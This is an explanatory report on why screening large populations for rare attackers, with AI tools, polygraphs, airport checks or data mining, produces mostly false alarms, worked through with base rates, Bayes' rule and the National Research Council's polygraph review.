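# AI threat assessment of the public when attackers are extremely rare

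## What it means to screen the public for danger

Screening the public for danger means checking large numbers of people for signs that one of them may hurt others. Nearly all of them have done nothing to attract attention. Airports have done this for decades with metal detectors, X-ray machines and trained officers. AI systems now also scan conversations with chatbots, analyze video from school and street cameras, and compare the faces of passers-by with photographs of wanted people. Each check either flags the person, which prompts somebody to look closer, or leads to no action.

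Attackers are extremely rare, which makes a system's flags hard to interpret. A system can make few mistakes per thousand people and still produce a list of suspects who are almost all harmless. The size of this problem depends on a few quantities that are often all called "accuracy", and on which of several different jobs the system is doing.

### Finding, judging and predicting

The simplest job is to find an object or a known person, such as a gun in a bag or a face that matches a photograph on a watchlist. The gun or the match either exists at the moment of the check or does not, and a human can usually confirm it. Errors still happen, and a false face match can take much longer to correct than a false gun alert, which a search can settle on the spot. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, researchers at the University of Virginia, describe one of each in Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false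 arrests and wrongful convictions*. In Baltimore in October 2025, an AI-enhanced camera system mistook a bag of Doritos in a 17-year-old's pocket for a gun. Police handcuffed and searched the boy, Taki Allen, and found the crumpled bag. Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, spent five months in jail after facial recognition software wrongly linked her to fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited.

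Judging whether someone is lying about a past event is harder. The polygraph is used to do this, by recording bodily responses such as breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The event either happened or did not, but the examinee may be the only person in the room who knows which. A confession or a document may settle the question years later, or it may never be settled.

Predicting that someone will do harm is a different problem, because the outcome is not yet settled. The person may be undecided or may lose interest, or a friend may talk them out of it. If police visit a man after an alert and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or he may never have planned one. No one can tell which from the record of that case alone.

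Success at finding weapons is little evidence of success at predicting attacks. In 2024 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) found 6,678 firearms at airport checkpoints, or 7.4 per million people screened, and about 94 percent were loaded (TSA, 2025). The agency's administrator responded by reminding travelers to unload a gun, lock it in a hard-sided case and declare it at check-in, which is advice for careless travelers. A gun in a carry-on bag shows that its owner broke a rule, but the X-ray image does little to show whether the owner meant to shoot anyone.

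The visible traits of past attackers also don't help much. The research organization CNA (2026) found that most perpetrators of mass public shootings in the United States were adult men. Perpetrators ranged in age from 11 to 72, with a mean of 33.9 and a standard deviation of 12.6. Tens of millions of American men are within one standard deviation of that mean, between about 21 and 46.

### Screening everyone and investigating someone

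In threat assessment, trained people investigate a particular person who has already caused concern. For example, a pupil tells a teacher about a classmate's plan for an attack, or a manager reports an employee's threats, and the assessors then interview those involved and check for weapons. Screening applies the same check to everyone who walks past a camera or opens an app, whether or not anyone has reported them.

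The difference matters because of the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of people screened who really are what the screen looks for. According to the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the base rate of guilt is usually above 10 percent when examiners investigate a specific incident and test only likely suspects. Among employees of national security agencies, the base rate of major security threats is "almost certainly far less than 1 percent". As an example, the Council counts one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Even if the true number of major threats were ten times the number reported in the press, the Council says, the base rate would still be very low.

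A method can earn a good reputation among detectives and still be no good for screening the public. Screening also leads to investigation, because a flag makes a stranger the subject of one. An investigator who then treats that stranger like an ordinary suspect is assuming that flagged people are as likely to be guilty as ordinary suspects, which may not be true.

Research on warning signs is mostly useful for investigation, when a team already has a worrying case and wants to know what to ask. *Sharing information to stop mass shootings (SISMS)* (Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi, 2026) studied 175 attackers whose words or behavior had given some warning before they struck. Together they carried out 171 mass public shootings in the United States from 1999 to 2024. But the study covered only attackers, so its data cannot show how many people behave in similar ways and never hurt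 anyone, which is the most important number for screening the whole public. Evidence that threat assessment itself prevents attacks is also thin here. ASIS International (2025), an association of security professionals, relays experts' speculation that better protocols in schools may have stopped some shootings.

### The terms, with 1,000 people

Suppose a system screens 1,000 people, 10 of whom are real threats. These numbers are invented, and the 1 percent base rate is far higher than it would be in any real screening of the public.

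| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless people | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of real threats that the screen flags, here 8 of 10, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless people that the screen flags, here 99 of 990, or 10 percent. Precision, called positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flags that are correct, here 8 of 107, or about 7.5 percent.

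People easily confuse the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless people who are flagged, with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table the false positive rate is 10 percent, yet more than 92 percent of the flags are on harmless people, because harmless people far outnumber dangerous ones.

A flag still raises the odds that a person is a threat. Before the screen, those odds were 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. Among flagged people they are 8 to 99, eight times higher. That factor of eight is the likelihood ratio, the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (80 percent over 10 percent). Bayes' rule says that the new odds always equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

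Accuracy in the everyday sense is the share of all 1,000 people whom the system classifies correctly. The screen in the table classifies 8 threats and 891 harmless people correctly, so it is 89.9 percent accurate. A screen that flags nobody would misclassify the 10 threats but classify the other 990 people correctly, making it 99 percent accurate. It would score higher than the screen in the table despite catching no threats, and its accuracy would rise as attackers became rarer. With one attacker in a million people, it would be 99.9999 percent accurate.

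A vendor who advertises "99 percent accuracy" may mean the share of threats that the system catches, the share of harmless people it does not flag, or the share of its alerts that are correct. A police officer who has just received an alert needs the last figure, which depends more than the other two on where the system is used.

Most detectors give each case a score and flag it when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more threats but also flags more harmless cases. In the example, a looser setting might catch 9 of the 10 threats but raise 198 false alarms instead of 99. Lungu and Johnson point out in Route Fifty that vendors or agencies often choose these settings quietly, although the choice determines when police action begins. A threshold of "95 percent confidence" means that at least 95 of every 100 alerts are correct only if someone has checked the scores against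 real outcomes in a population with the same base rate as the one being watched.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random threat above a random harmless person. With 10 threats and 990 harmless people, the AUC is the share of the 9,900 possible pairs in which the threat has the higher score, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A system that gives everyone the same score and flags nobody is right about 99 percent of these people, but its AUC is only 0.5. The AUC doesn't take base rates into account, so an operator can't work out from a high AUC alone how many alerts will be false.

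All of these calculations require ground truth, an independent record of who or what really was a threat. In the field, this record is usually incomplete. An operator can follow up the 107 flagged people and learn something about precision. But nobody checks the unflagged group, which contains 891 harmless people and the 2 missed threats, so those threats are discovered only if they attack.

### How rare attackers are

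Even counting completed attacks takes some care. *Mass Public Shootings in America* (Schildkraut, Elsass and colleagues, 2026) counts 20 mass public shootings in the United States in 2025, each by a different man acting alone. The gunfire killed 36 people and injured 97. To be counted, a shooting must kill or injure more than one person in a public or populated place, and the attacker must have picked the victims and place at random or for their symbolic value. The definition excludes gang violence and terrorism. Because it covers only shooting, the casualty totals leave out the 14 people whom a driver killed with his vehicle in New Orleans on New Year's Day before he opened fire.

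Other definitions give other totals, and NPR's *After a wave of horrific shootings, gun violence trends put recent attacks* (2025) explains that no definition is universal. The FBI counts "active shooter" incidents, in which someone tries to kill people with a gun in a populated area. It recorded 48 in 2023 and 24 in 2024, according to Security Management's *U.S. Active Shooter Incidents Decreased in 2024* (2025), and 34 in 2025.

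The FBI listed four active shooter incidents at schools and colleges in 2025. In *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, David Riedman, who created the K-12 School Shooting Database, counts eight at elementary and secondary schools alone, though his total seems to include two incidents with replica guns. Sources also differ on how to classify the August 2025 attack at Annunciation Catholic School in Minneapolis, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded 27. Schildkraut and colleagues class it as a school shooting, while the FBI, by Riedman's account, put it under houses of worship. The database of mass killings that ASIS International describes omits it because only two people died. If experts cannot agree on how to record an attack of that size, the ground truth for vaguer outcomes, such as "posed a serious threat", will be even less reliable.

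These disputes move the count by a factor of two or so. The populations under screening are larger by many orders of magnitude.

Air travel has the best figures. Ha McNeill, then the senior official in charge of TSA, told a House committee that the agency screened 906.7 million passengers in 2025 (McNeill (2026), in *Oversight of the Department of Homeland Security*). AirAdvisor's *TSA Checkpoint Travel Numbers* (2026) notes that this figure counts screenings rather than distinct people, since it includes crew and repeat travelers. Screenings are the right unit for false alarms because a frequent flyer risks a wrong flag on every trip. If each of the 20 gunmen of 2025 had passed through a checkpoint once that year, attackers would have made up one in about 45 million screenings. At the 2024 rate, guns at checkpoints are some 300 times more common than that.

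Chatbots have a larger population to screen, and the figures are less certain. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to the Serbian news site Naslovi.net (*ChatGPT koristi više od 1,2 milijarde ljudi svake nedelje*, 2026). The true number may be lower, because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). Because these users live all over the world, the comparison needs a global number of attackers rather than the American total of 20. If the world had 50 times as many, and all 1,000 used ChatGPT, they would be one in 1.2 million users. If the true number of users were half the reported figure, they would be one in 600,000.

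American schools enroll tens of millions of pupils, but only one of the 20 attackers whom Schildkraut and colleagues counted in 2025 was under 20, a boy of 16. Several people who attacked schools that year came from outside the school. Riedman describes an elderly man who opened fire in a school lobby in Texas during a drum competition, and a man who fired 30 shots at the front of a middle school in Illinois at dismissal. A system that read every pupil's messages would not have found either man.

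All these ratios count only people who carried out an attack, but a useful screen would also catch those who planned one and gave up, or whom police stopped in time. Nobody has a good count of them. Suppose there were 100 for every completed attack, or 2,000 a year. If each flew once, they would still account for only about one in 450,000 airport screenings. An operator can raise the base rate further by widening the target, for instance to any serious violence. That would include much of the violence that happens at home, where 67 percent of the mass killings since 2006 in the database that ASIS International describes took place. People may reveal such plans to a chatbot, but an airport checkpoint probably won't detect them. But with a wider target, "threat" covers very different people, and each kind may give different signs.

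### What each kind of evidence can measure

No single source of evidence fills in every cell of the table for a real public screen. The National Research Council's polygraph review can show what happens when agencies use a test that has some value with suspects to screen a whole workforce. Laboratory experiments on lying and hostile intent can measure sensitivity and false positive rates because the experimenter decides who lies, but the stakes are low and liars are far more common than in ordinary life. Audits of the program that trained US airport officers to watch for suspicious behavior can show whether the agency had grounds for its list of signs and what happened to the travelers it flagged. Field records of AI systems in schools, streets and cars can show how many alerts were correct, but only rarely how many threats were missed. Reports by chatbot companies can give the number of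 users they refer to police, but researchers can't calculate precision unless someone follows up those cases. Benchmark tests of AI monitors, which are models or classifiers that check another AI system for misbehavior, label every case, so researchers can compute every quantity in the table, but only for a mix of cases they chose themselves.

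## Why rare dangers produce mostly false alarms

In the invented population of 1,000 people, more than nine in ten of those flagged were harmless, even though one person in 100 was a real threat. Attackers among airline passengers or chatbot users are probably rarer than one in a million. At that rate, almost everyone flagged would be harmless, even with a much better screen.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

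Take N people, of whom a share p are threats, and a screen with sensitivity s and false positive rate f. The screen flags N × p × s threats and N × (1 − p) × f harmless people. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged person is a threat:

odds after a flag = p / (1 − p) × s / f

These are the prior odds (the odds before screening) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, as Bayes' rule requires. N cancels out, so a larger population produces more flags but not a larger share of false ones.

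Suppose that 100 million people pass through a screen and 100 of them are planning an attack. The screen flags 99 percent of attackers and 1 percent of harmless people. It flags 99 attackers and 999,999 of the 99,999,900 harmless people, so about 1 flag in 10,100 is correct. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same result, since prior odds of 1 to 999,999 times a likelihood ratio of 99 come to 1 to 10,101.

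| Screen | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 99 | 999,999 | 1 in 10,102 |
| Perfect sensitivity | 100 | 999,999 | 1 in 10,001 |
| False positive rate of 0.1% | 99 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,011 |
| False positive rate of 0.01% | 99 | 10,000 | 1 in 102 |
| False positive rate of one in a million | 99 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten makes the share of flags that are correct about ten times higher, while catching the last attacker barely changes it. For half of the flags to be correct, the screen must flag only as many harmless people as attackers, which here means 99 out of nearly 100 million, or about one in a million. As a rule of thumb, this requires a false positive rate about equal to the base rate times the sensitivity.

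### From psychological tests to computer intrusions

Psychologists analyzed this problem in the 1950s. *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (Rosen, 1954) used suicide to illustrate the limits on predicting any infrequent behavior. *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) argued that a psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than a clinician could make from the base rates alone.

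That standard is hard to meet when the condition is rare. In the example of 100 million people, flagging nobody makes 100 mistakes, while the screen makes about a million. A screen makes fewer mistakes than flagging nobody only if its precision exceeds one half, meaning that more than half of its flags are correct. But counting mistakes this way gives a missed attack and a false alarm equal weight, which few people responsible for security would accept. A screen that fails the standard can still be worth running if missed attacks do far more harm than false alarms.

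According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen also noticed that their colleagues wrongly assumed that the share of patients with a diagnosis who show a sign equals the share of people with the sign who have the diagnosis. Anyone who screens the public with a list of past attackers' warning signs risks the same mistake.

Computer administrators encountered this problem when they began using software to search their logs for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small office with a couple of dozen users, a few tens of workstations and one security officer. Its computers write a million log records a day. If there were two intrusions a day and each affected ten records, 20 records would show signs of an intrusion, or one in 50,000.

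With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that never misses an intrusion would be right in 66 percent of its alarms. A more realistic detector that catches 70 percent of intrusions would be right in 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what a detector can do. He grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 100 false alarms a day. At most two alarms a day would be real, and he expected people to stop caring when an alarm went off.

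Axelsson then compared published test results with his target of catching 70 percent of intrusions at a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors, which flag unusual activity, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some other systems came close to the target, including the best performer in an evaluation for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. But detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply when the testers used attacks that were new to the detectors. False alarm rates did not rise correspondingly, and Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the ordinary traffic. Unusual but harmless traffic might have set off many more false alarms.

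### Two tests in a row

The obvious remedy is to give a second, more accurate test to only the people the first screen flags. If the two tests err independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. Two tests with ratios of 50 each have a combined ratio of 2,500, which raises odds of 1 in a million to about 1 in 400.

Suppose each test catches 90 percent of attackers and flags 1.8 percent of harmless people, which gives a ratio of 50. Of the 100 million people, the first test leaves 90 attackers and 1.8 million others. The second leaves 81 attackers and 32,400 others. The list is now much shorter, but investigators have missed 19 attackers instead of 10, because an attacker has to set off both tests to stay on it. A third test of the same quality would bring the odds of a real threat to about 1 to 8, and a fourth to about 6 to 1, but by then 34 of the 100 attackers would have dropped off the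 list.

All of this holds only if harmless people who set off the first test are no more likely than other harmless people to set off the second, and the same is true among attackers. This assumption of independence is often implausible. A novelist who asks a chatbot about poisons may set off a keyword filter and then, for the same reason, a second model that reads the same conversation.

If the second test flags half of the harmless people flagged by the first, instead of 1.8 percent, 81 attackers remain among 900,000 harmless people, or about 1 for every 11,000. The second test then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 in this group, however well it performs on the general public. If it always agreed with the first test, it would add nothing. A buyer therefore needs to know the second test's false positive rate among people the first test has already flagged. That rate is more likely to be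 low if the two tests use different evidence.

In *Information Awareness*, Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) argued for screening in stages. They were responding to critics of Total Information Awareness, a DARPA research program on searching large databases for signs of terrorism. The critics had assumed that software would sort unconnected individuals into terrorists and non-terrorists in a single pass. Jensen and his colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of five people, with 2 percent of the groups consisting entirely of terrorists. Each person had four links to others, on average half of them within the group.

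A first pass gave everybody a noisy suspicion score. A second pass replaced each score with the average for that person and everyone linked to them. An innocent person with an unluckily high score usually had low-scoring contacts, so the average came down. Members of a terrorist group tended to pull one another's scores up. The second pass did better than the first at every threshold. In another version, the system collected links only for the 2 percent of people with the highest scores and for their contacts. This version stayed moderately accurate while using the complete records of only about 10 percent of the population.

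Jensen and colleagues stated the conditions their results depended on. Links between people barely help find attackers who have no contact with other attackers, and each of the 20 men who carried out mass public shootings in the United States in 2025 acted alone. If the first pass makes the same mistake about a whole family or circle of friends, the second pass makes the mistake look better supported. The simulated population had a base rate of 2 percent, which is 20,000 times one in a million. Better ranking would help in a real population too, but most of the people at the top of the list could still be harmless.

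### Screening the same people again

The same person may be checked many times, as when a commuter passes a camera twice a day or a chatbot checks every message a user sends. If a check has a false positive rate of 1 percent and its errors are independent, a harmless person has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of passing it 100 times in a row, so 63 percent of harmless people are flagged at least once. If the operator then suspects anyone who has ever been flagged, even a good check has a likelihood ratio below 1.6, meaning that an attacker is less than 1.6 times as likely as a harmless person to become a suspect.

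If errors were independent, the operator could tell attackers from harmless people by counting each person's flags. Over 100 checks, a harmless person would get about one flag, and an attacker who showed signs every time would get about 99. But errors tend to recur for the same people. A camera system that misreads a person's limp will misread it every day. In the extreme case, the same 1 percent of harmless people set off every check and the rest never do. The total number of false flags is the same, an average of one per harmless person over 100 checks, but a small group receives all of them and looks more suspicious each time.

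In a well-known letter to Congress criticizing Total Information Awareness, the US public policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery considered a system that was 99.9 percent accurate and checked everyone in the country monthly. It warned that such a system could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen and colleagues replied that this estimate assumed errors were independent from month to month, which was unlikely, and that the assumption could have inflated the figure as much as tenfold. Even after a tenfold reduction, the system would still wrongly identify hundreds of thousands of people a year.

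A single check that looks for many things at once also produces more coincidental matches. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, considers a system that tracks 1,000 attributes, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5 percent chance of matching a suspicious profile on each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it flags about 226 of every million innocent people, because the average innocent person already matches five attributes and there are a vast number of ways to match ten more.

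Raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 would bring the false alert rate in this example below one per million, though the system would then miss any attacker with only 15 to 19 matches. This rate assumes that the attributes are independent, but they often are not. Someone who works near one suspicious address will also pass the neighboring ones, and Pollanen shows that such correlation makes alerts less reliable. Groups under heavier surveillance also face many more false alerts. In the same model, people with ten expected matches instead of five have a rate of about 8 percent, roughly 370 times as high.

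### Too few attacks to learn from

So far this report has assumed a value for the sensitivity. In practice, a developer has to find signs that distinguish attackers from everyone else, and the training data also contains few attackers. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) bases its case against searching databases for future terrorists on this scarcity. Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

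Jonas and Harper compared terrorism with credit card fraud, where developers can train models on many thousands of known cases a year. Major terrorist incidents came only once or twice every few years, and each differed from the last in planning and execution. Without a pattern to look for, an agency might flag anything unusual. Jonas and Harper thought this could be worse than searching at random, because terrorists could defeat it by acting as normally as possible.

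Harper (2025) made the argument again in *Counterterrorism Security Conundrums and the Demerits of Watch-Listing*, when a Senate committee was examining Quiet Skies, a federal program for monitoring selected air travelers. He contrasted terrorism with theft, violence and fraud, which are common enough for police to learn what they look like. Agencies have seen too few terrorist attacks to do the same, he said, and they fixate on the last kind that frightened people. A watchlist also has to keep up as people change, such as when someone hateful but inept acquires the skill and will to act.

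Jonas and Harper gave one example of a system that did seem to find terrorists. Shortly after September 11, 2001, Hank Asher, who owned a data company called Seisint, searched its records for people with traits that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. He produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper stressed that more than 99 percent of the list was wrong. Yet one in 240 would be a remarkable result for a forecast made before the attacks, since the 19 hijackers amounted to about one in every 16 million people in the United States. They also raised a more serious objection, that Asher already knew who had attacked and how. His list shows that someone can describe attackers after an attack, but it gives little idea of how many future attackers the same description would catch.

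Kim Taipale, who ran a research center on technology and national security, answered them at a Senate hearing a month after their paper appeared. Taipale (2007) argued in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* that a system can learn from the more common activities that precede attacks, such as identity theft, money transfers, weapons purchases and surveillance of targets, so it doesn't need to learn from completed attacks. Developers can build a separate model for each activity and combine the results. They can also ask experts to plan imaginary attacks, based on what is known about real ones, and look for the traces such plans would leave.

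This is a good reply for organized plots, which need money, equipment and communication. Taipale was mostly concerned with attacks large enough to threaten national security, which he said generally still required some organization. The reply is weaker for a man who owns a gun legally and tells nobody his plans. Models of preparatory activity also flag people who have other reasons for the same activity, so a developer still needs to know how many gun buyers or travelers with false papers go on to attack anyone.

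### Proving that a screen works

A developer who has built an excellent screen will still struggle to prove it, because a test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If a screen's true false positive rate is f, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n harmless people is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without any deaths or complications.

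If a system raises no false alarms in a test on 1,000 harmless people, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that its false positive rate is below about 0.3 percent. At that rate, screening 100 million people would flag about 300,000 harmless ones. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million harmless cases with no false alarms. The cases have to be independent and typical of the people being screened, so 1,000 checks on each of 3,000 office workers would not be enough.

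After 1,000 clean results, 0.3 percent is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, but the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a cautious upper bound in later calculations can backfire. It recommends stating explicitly what people already know about the likely rate and carrying the full uncertainty through the calculations.

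Sensitivity is harder to establish because the test needs attackers. If a screen catches 10 out of 10 known attackers, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on its sensitivity is only about 74 percent, since a screen with that sensitivity would catch all ten about 5 percent of the time. Showing that sensitivity exceeds 99 percent requires catching about 300 attackers without a miss. American airports screen 3 million people in little more than a day, but at the 2025 rate, the United States would take 15 years to have 300 mass public shooters. Those cases would be a valid test only if the developer had not used them to design the screen and later attackers behaved the same way.

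### When a mostly wrong list is still useful

Screening for something rare can still be worthwhile. Hospitals test newborns for rare metabolic disorders, and most babies with a positive first result turn out to be healthy. Doctors accept these false alarms because they can run a more accurate test quickly and at little risk, and because early treatment helps the few who are ill.

Jonas and Harper made the opposite point with a medical example in which the follow-up is harsher. They imagined a test with 99 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate for a disease that affects one American in 1,000. Testing 300 million people would detect 297,000 of the sick and lead to unnecessary biopsies for nearly 3 million healthy people. About 9 percent of the positive results would be correct, far more than in the example of 100 attackers. The biopsy makes the program unattractive. If the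 second test were cheap and harmless instead, the same figures might justify screening everyone.

False alarms about violence are harder to resolve than those in medical screening, where a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. If investigators search and find no weapons and no written plan, they still cannot rule out a later attack.

Prior information can also make flags far more reliable. The National Research Council describes a polygraph test that catches half of all liars. Among criminal suspects with a 50 percent chance of being guilty, 81 percent of the people who fail it are lying. In a population with one liar in 1,000, that share falls to 0.4 percent. For this reason, Taipale proposed that agencies start with a "risk-adjusted" group, where the base rate is already higher than in the general public.

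Suppose tips and earlier threats point to 100,000 of the 100 million people, including 50 of the 100 attackers. The screen with a likelihood ratio of 99 would flag about 50 attackers and 1,000 harmless people in this group, so about one flagged person in 21 would be an attacker, instead of one in 10,100. But the other 50 attackers would never go through the screen. The gain also shrinks if the screen reacts to the same behavior that produced the tips, because the screen and the tips would then share errors.

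Taipale's other reply was that critics judged flags by the wrong comparison. In marketing, a mailing list with a 5 percent response rate halves the cost of finding each customer if random mailing gets 2.5 percent. Marketers call this improvement "lift". Abbott Analytics (2010), a data-mining blog, relays a similar defense from someone at the National Security Agency, who expected to be wrong 99 percent of the time but called 1 percent "far better than 1 in 100 million". That would be a real improvement, but moving from one in 100 million to 1 percent takes a likelihood ratio of about a million, roughly 10,000 times that of the screen with 99 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate.

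How precise flags need to be depends on what the agency does with them. If a reviewer spends one minute on each of the million flags in the main example, the work takes about eight person-years. Investigating each flag for two days would take about 8,000 person-years. But a quick review is a second test, and it helps only if the reviewer can tell from the file who is dangerous. A step that takes an agency little effort may also harm the person flagged. Harper (2007), testifying at the same hearing as Taipale, objected that law-abiding Americans would be investigated for lawful behavior. Taipale wanted agencies to use a flag only as a reason to look further, never as proof of guilt or as an automatic trigger for serious consequences. Without that limit, his argument for tolerating false flags is much weaker.

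The error rates used in Bayes' rule have to come from outside it. Axelsson called his own starting probabilities subjective and asked for measurements. He also wrote that proving intrusion detectors could never meet his standard would take as much work as proving that they could. The same holds for screening people. Suppose 100 people in a population of 100 million are attackers. A screen that caught 99 percent of them and flagged only one harmless person in 10 million would produce 99 correct flags and about 10 false ones. No theorem rules out such a screen, but its developer would have to demonstrate those error rates on real people.

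## The National Academies' review of polygraph screening

In October 2002, a committee of the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, finished reviewing decades of attempts to measure the error rates of the polygraph, a test used in security screening. The committee had to judge whether the polygraph, which helps detectives with suspects, can also find spies among thousands of loyal employees.

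### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while a person answers yes-or-no questions. These do not measure lying directly, so examiners infer a lie when the body reacts more strongly to some questions than to others.

In a common version of the comparison question test, "relevant" questions are about the matter under investigation, such as passing on classified information. Comparison questions are about minor wrongs that most people have committed, such as stealing a small object from work. In theory, an honest employee worries more about the comparison questions, while a spy worries more about the relevant ones. The Energy Department screened its employees with a test of this type.

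In a concealed information test, the examiner might list five possible points of entry for a burglary suspect and look for a reaction to the real one, which an innocent person would not recognize. Screeners can't normally use this test because they have no particular event to ask about.

The National Research Council found the theory behind the polygraph weak. An honest person afraid of being disbelieved can react the same way as a liar afraid of being caught. The committee therefore expected better equipment and scoring to bring only modest gains.

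The National Academies also worried that truthful members of stigmatized groups might look deceptive more often, though the evidence for this was limited. In one set of Defense Department training examinations, false positives were significantly more common among truthful Black examinees than among truthful white ones. A separate set of 375 tests showed no reliable difference in accuracy.

### Why Congress asked for the review

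Congress ordered polygraph testing at the Energy Department in October 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the program covered 13,000 employees at first and about 20,000 after an expansion the next year, but the National Research Council puts the initial number at about 1,300. Partly because employees at the department's nuclear weapons laboratories kept objecting, Congress asked in 2001 for a scientific review and told the department to base a new program on the findings.

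The committee collected 217 reports describing 194 studies that compared polygraph readings with the truth. Its staff looked for studies that other researchers could repeat and that included both guilty and innocent people. Each study also had to establish who was lying without relying on the polygraph, and the people scoring the charts could not know who that was. Two committee members then reviewed each study the staff selected. According to the National Research Council, 57 studies were good enough for estimating accuracy.

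All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, and most were laboratory experiments in which volunteers took part in a mock crime. Many of the volunteers were students or military trainees, and little happened to them if they failed. The committee judged the evidence to be of low quality. Most of the relevant studies fell short of what the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health would normally fund.

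### Better than chance, and probably overstated

The laboratory studies covered 3,099 examinations and had a median AUC of 0.86. Seven sets of field data, mostly from police and examiners' case files, covered another 582 examinations and had a median AUC of 0.89. Results varied widely across studies. At settings that flagged roughly 10 percent of truthful people, the laboratory tests caught from 43 to 100 percent of liars. The committee concluded that tests about specific incidents can separate lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection".

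The National Research Council thought that both laboratory and field studies overstated the polygraph's accuracy. Laboratory examiners work under controlled conditions, soon after a clear-cut event. Field studies often rely on confessions to establish the truth, and the polygraph result can affect who confesses. Suppose a guilty suspect fails the test and confesses when the examiner presses him. Researchers can count this as a correct result. If another guilty suspect passes, nobody presses him, he never confesses, and his case stays out of the study. This is verification bias, which arises here because investigators check people who fail more thoroughly than people who pass.

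A review of many studies can show that an effect recurs across laboratories and can expose a flaw the studies share, but it can't correct that flaw without better data. The committee could not say how far the published figures exceeded real accuracy, and averaging 57 studies of specific incidents could not show how accurate polygraph screening is. The agencies that ran screening programs could not supply the missing data either, because they did not record their results in a form that would let anyone calculate accuracy.

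### Why screening is harder than investigation

The National Research Council held that polygraph accuracy in screening is "almost certainly lower" than in tests about specific incidents, because screening questions have to be more general. A detective can ask a suspect, "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", but a screening examiner has to ask something like "Have you ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee who once talked too freely to a spouse may not know whether the honest answer is yes, and two people with the same minor lapse may react differently. General wording also makes the relevant questions more like the comparison questions, which reduces the contrast that the test depends on.

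Little research tested screening directly. Four of the 57 studies simulated it by staging an incident and then asking general questions. In one of these, a Defense Department study of the test that the Energy Department used, the test had an AUC of 0.90, with a sensitivity of about 85 percent and a false positive rate of about 22 percent. But when truthful people failed, the examiners questioned them further, and some were dropped from the study after giving an innocent explanation for their reactions. Nobody looked for similar reasons to remove liars, and dropping only false positives makes a test look more accurate than it is.

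The only available study of real screening covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. It reported an AUC of 0.81 but did not meet the committee's minimum standards. The examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, which are much easier to check than espionage.

In some studies, examiners could tell that a person was lying but not which answer was the lie. An examiner might therefore press a spy about the wrong question, hear a confession to some minor lapse and consider the matter settled. Screening job applicants adds another uncertain step, because the agency has to guess from past conduct, such as drug use, whether someone will later betray secrets. The committee found no explicit, plausible theory connecting such conduct to later betrayal.

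### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's committee imagined screening 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, using a test with an AUC of 0.90, which is more accurate than it expected a real screening polygraph to be. It calculated the results at two thresholds, one that catches most of the spies and one that clears most of the loyal employees. The last two columns follow from its figures.

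| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Total who fail | Precision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 1,606 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 41 | 4.9% | 51 |

One in 201 people who fail at the first threshold is a spy, compared with about one in 20 at the second. At the second threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass and keep their jobs and access.

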